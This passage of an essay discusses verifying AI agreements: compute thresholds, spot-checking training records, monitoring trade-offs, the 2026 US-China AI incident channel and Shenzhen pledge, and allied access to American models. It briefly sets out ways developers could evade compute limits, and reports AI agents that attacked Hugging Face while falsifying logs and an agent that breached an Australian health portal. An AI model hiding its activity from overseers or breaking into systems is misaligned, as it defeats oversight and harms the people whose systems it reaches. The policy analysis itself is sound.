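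The computation used in a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law on frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. If the secretariat read the records once every three months, it might learn about a forbidden run two months after the developer had finished and copied the model. Daley says that this would be too late to serve as a warning, so he wants checks during training.

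A developer could also split the run between four sites with 25,000 chips each. Each site would do 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the run would avoid the limit unless someone noticed that all four were working on the same model. If improved methods halved the computation needed each year, after two years a legal run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as those the limit was meant to catch. Some models also give better answers when they take longer over each one, without any new training. Daley accepts that the threshold would need regular revision.

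MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes ways to check the records, such as repeating a fraction of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. Suppose a developer disguises a forbidden run as 500 ordinary jobs, and the checkers repeat one job in 100 at random. The chance that they miss every false entry is less than 1 percent (0.99^500). If the developer needs only 50 false entries, the chance rises to about 60 percent. The method therefore suits large runs. It cannot find chips that nobody declared, so the secretariat would need the lists.

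MIRI also notes that large training runs need very fast links between chips. Monitors could look for the resulting pattern of electricity use and network traffic without reading anyone's code, or the agreement could limit the speed of the links.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) hopes such tools will make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Daley is less hopeful, and the table shows the trade-off in his example.

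| What monitors look at | What it tells them about the agreement | What else they may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of chips | Whether a country could carry out a large undeclared run | How fast it could mobilise its computing power |
| How busy the chips are | Whether the declared total is plausible | Bottlenecks, outages and which sites do national security work |
| Links and network traffic | Whether many chips are working on one model | How a laboratory organises its training |
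| Reports over many months | Whether runs stay below the threshold | How often a laboratory experiments, and when its next model is due |

Each item looks fairly harmless by itself. But a rival could combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers, and could store them until it had better AI to analyse them. The inspected country therefore has to consider what the data might reveal in five years.

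Better monitoring can produce new objections. A government that fears spying provides less data. The gaps leave doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis may catch more cheating, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, so it may not help the two sides agree.

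Daley's main remedy is to design the checks so that the inspected country can see exactly what they collect and pass on. The 1987 missile treaty offers a small example of a narrow check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, without opening the missiles. No instrument can similarly show whether an AI model is dangerous, although a monitor can count the operations used to produce it.

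Daley also wants independent teams to test whether proposed ways of cheating would work, so that opponents can't defeat an agreement by citing one that works only in theory. He admits that these measures would slow the cycle of objections but not end it.

His agreement also needs both governments to want warning, so it would appeal most to governments that think they might be taken by surprise. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent would give that lead away by declaring its runs. American officials who believed Groves's forecast of a long monopoly were in much the same position in 1946.

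### Preparing before politics allows it

Panda thinks politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and probably will be for AI too. He still advises doing the technical preparation now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends that governments build an incomplete verification system for AI early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they are willing.

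The history of the test ban shows why this could help. If the two countries had tested their instruments together before the Geneva talks of 1958, the Soviet side would have had less reason to suspect the later American data. American and Soviet scientists finally did something similar in 1988, when they measured an explosion at each other's test site. Two years later the governments ratified the 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests.

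Good preparation does not guarantee that a treaty will take effect. Daley points to an international group of scientific experts that spent two decades developing methods for monitoring a complete nuclear test ban. Governments used its work in the 1996 treaty, which still has not taken effect. He thinks AI is changing too fast for a programme that long, and suggests short rounds of testing that outsiders could begin without official talks. This seems sensible and cheap. A method tested in 2026 may be useless for the chips of 2030, but the contacts made between the testers will remain.

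### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Confidence-building measures require the least of a government, so it can accept them while still hoping to win the race. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and see these measures as another tool governments could use. The United States and China tried some in the autumn of 2026.

When Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington in late September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the new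 dialogue would meet by November. The September wording in the table comes from War on the Rocks.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent misuse; AI "must be kept under human control" |
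| November, Shenzhen | Humans always take part in military decisions that use AI | The countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The Americans announced a new institution, while the Chinese said that talks would continue. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to reveal.

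VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold and find technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

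Sisson's distinction may be hard to draw during a crisis. A government whose hospitals have just lost their computers may not believe that the attack was an accident, and a deliberate attacker would also claim that it was. In 1967 Soviet leaders could check Johnson's hotline message about the *Liberty* against what American aircraft were doing. An escaped AI agent is harder to watch, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even so, a prompt warning that the other side can partly check is better than no warning.

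Lonergan considers the September agreement a confidence-building measure, because it has no verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI. She is cautiously optimistic, since the Cold War rivals built on such measures. The hotline of 1963 led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended their use to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American election, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in it.

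Lonergan also warns that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a voluntary European agreement. Negotiations may also become an end in themselves.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November.

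The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, and that "no major military operation" should start without it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the two countries' 2024 promise to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But the Chinese wording in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) mentions only keeping AI under human control, not military operations.

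The promise would also be very hard to check. An officer who approves an AI's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision, and satellites can't show how long the officer thought about it. The promise may still be useful if it leads each army to design its systems with a person in charge, which both armies have their own reasons to do.

The leaders discussed AI by November, as promised, but it is less clear whether the dialogue held a separate session or whether the incident channel had begun to work. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

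Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was developing its own, and that China was probably "many years behind".

This resembles the attempt to corner the world's uranium in the 1940s, which slowed Stalin but did not stop him. Bessent could still be right, since advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium ore is to mine. But if the controls lead China to build its own chip industry, they will also make any future agreement harder to verify. American companies know roughly how many chips they have sold to China, but a Chinese industry could keep its output secret.

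In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, consultant George Chen expects the US and Chinese governments to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly because success there can build trust. Osgood also advised small steps in 1962. However, trust built through soybean trade may not carry over to talks about chips.

### Allies and access to American models

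Aschenbrenner wants the American project to include allies. He suggests an alliance, similar to the Quebec Agreement, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would pool their resources and promise not to use superintelligence against each other. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, much as in the non-proliferation treaty.

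The Quebec Agreement is an odd model for a lasting alliance, since Congress broke it three years later without knowing it existed. Aschenbrenner says Congress should know about the AI project, which would largely avoid this problem. A close alliance might also frighten China, just as Vannevar Bush feared in 1944 that an Anglo-American monopoly would frighten the Soviet Union.

American allies already have reasons to wonder how reliable their access to American chips and AI models is. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners buy advanced chips freely but set limits for most other countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18, and the European Commission objected. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. A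 hospital in an allied country that relied on either model to defend its computers would have lost access to it.

The McMahon Act shut Britain and Canada out of American nuclear research in much the same way, until the Americans needed uranium. Today's allies have something just as useful to offer. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. If cooperation again depends on what each side can offer, these countries should be in a stronger position than Britain was. Countries that only buy American AI will have less to bargain with.

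American AI models also pose risks to US allies. VOA reports that Australia says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Australia might reasonably ask for the kind of incident channel the United States has offered China.
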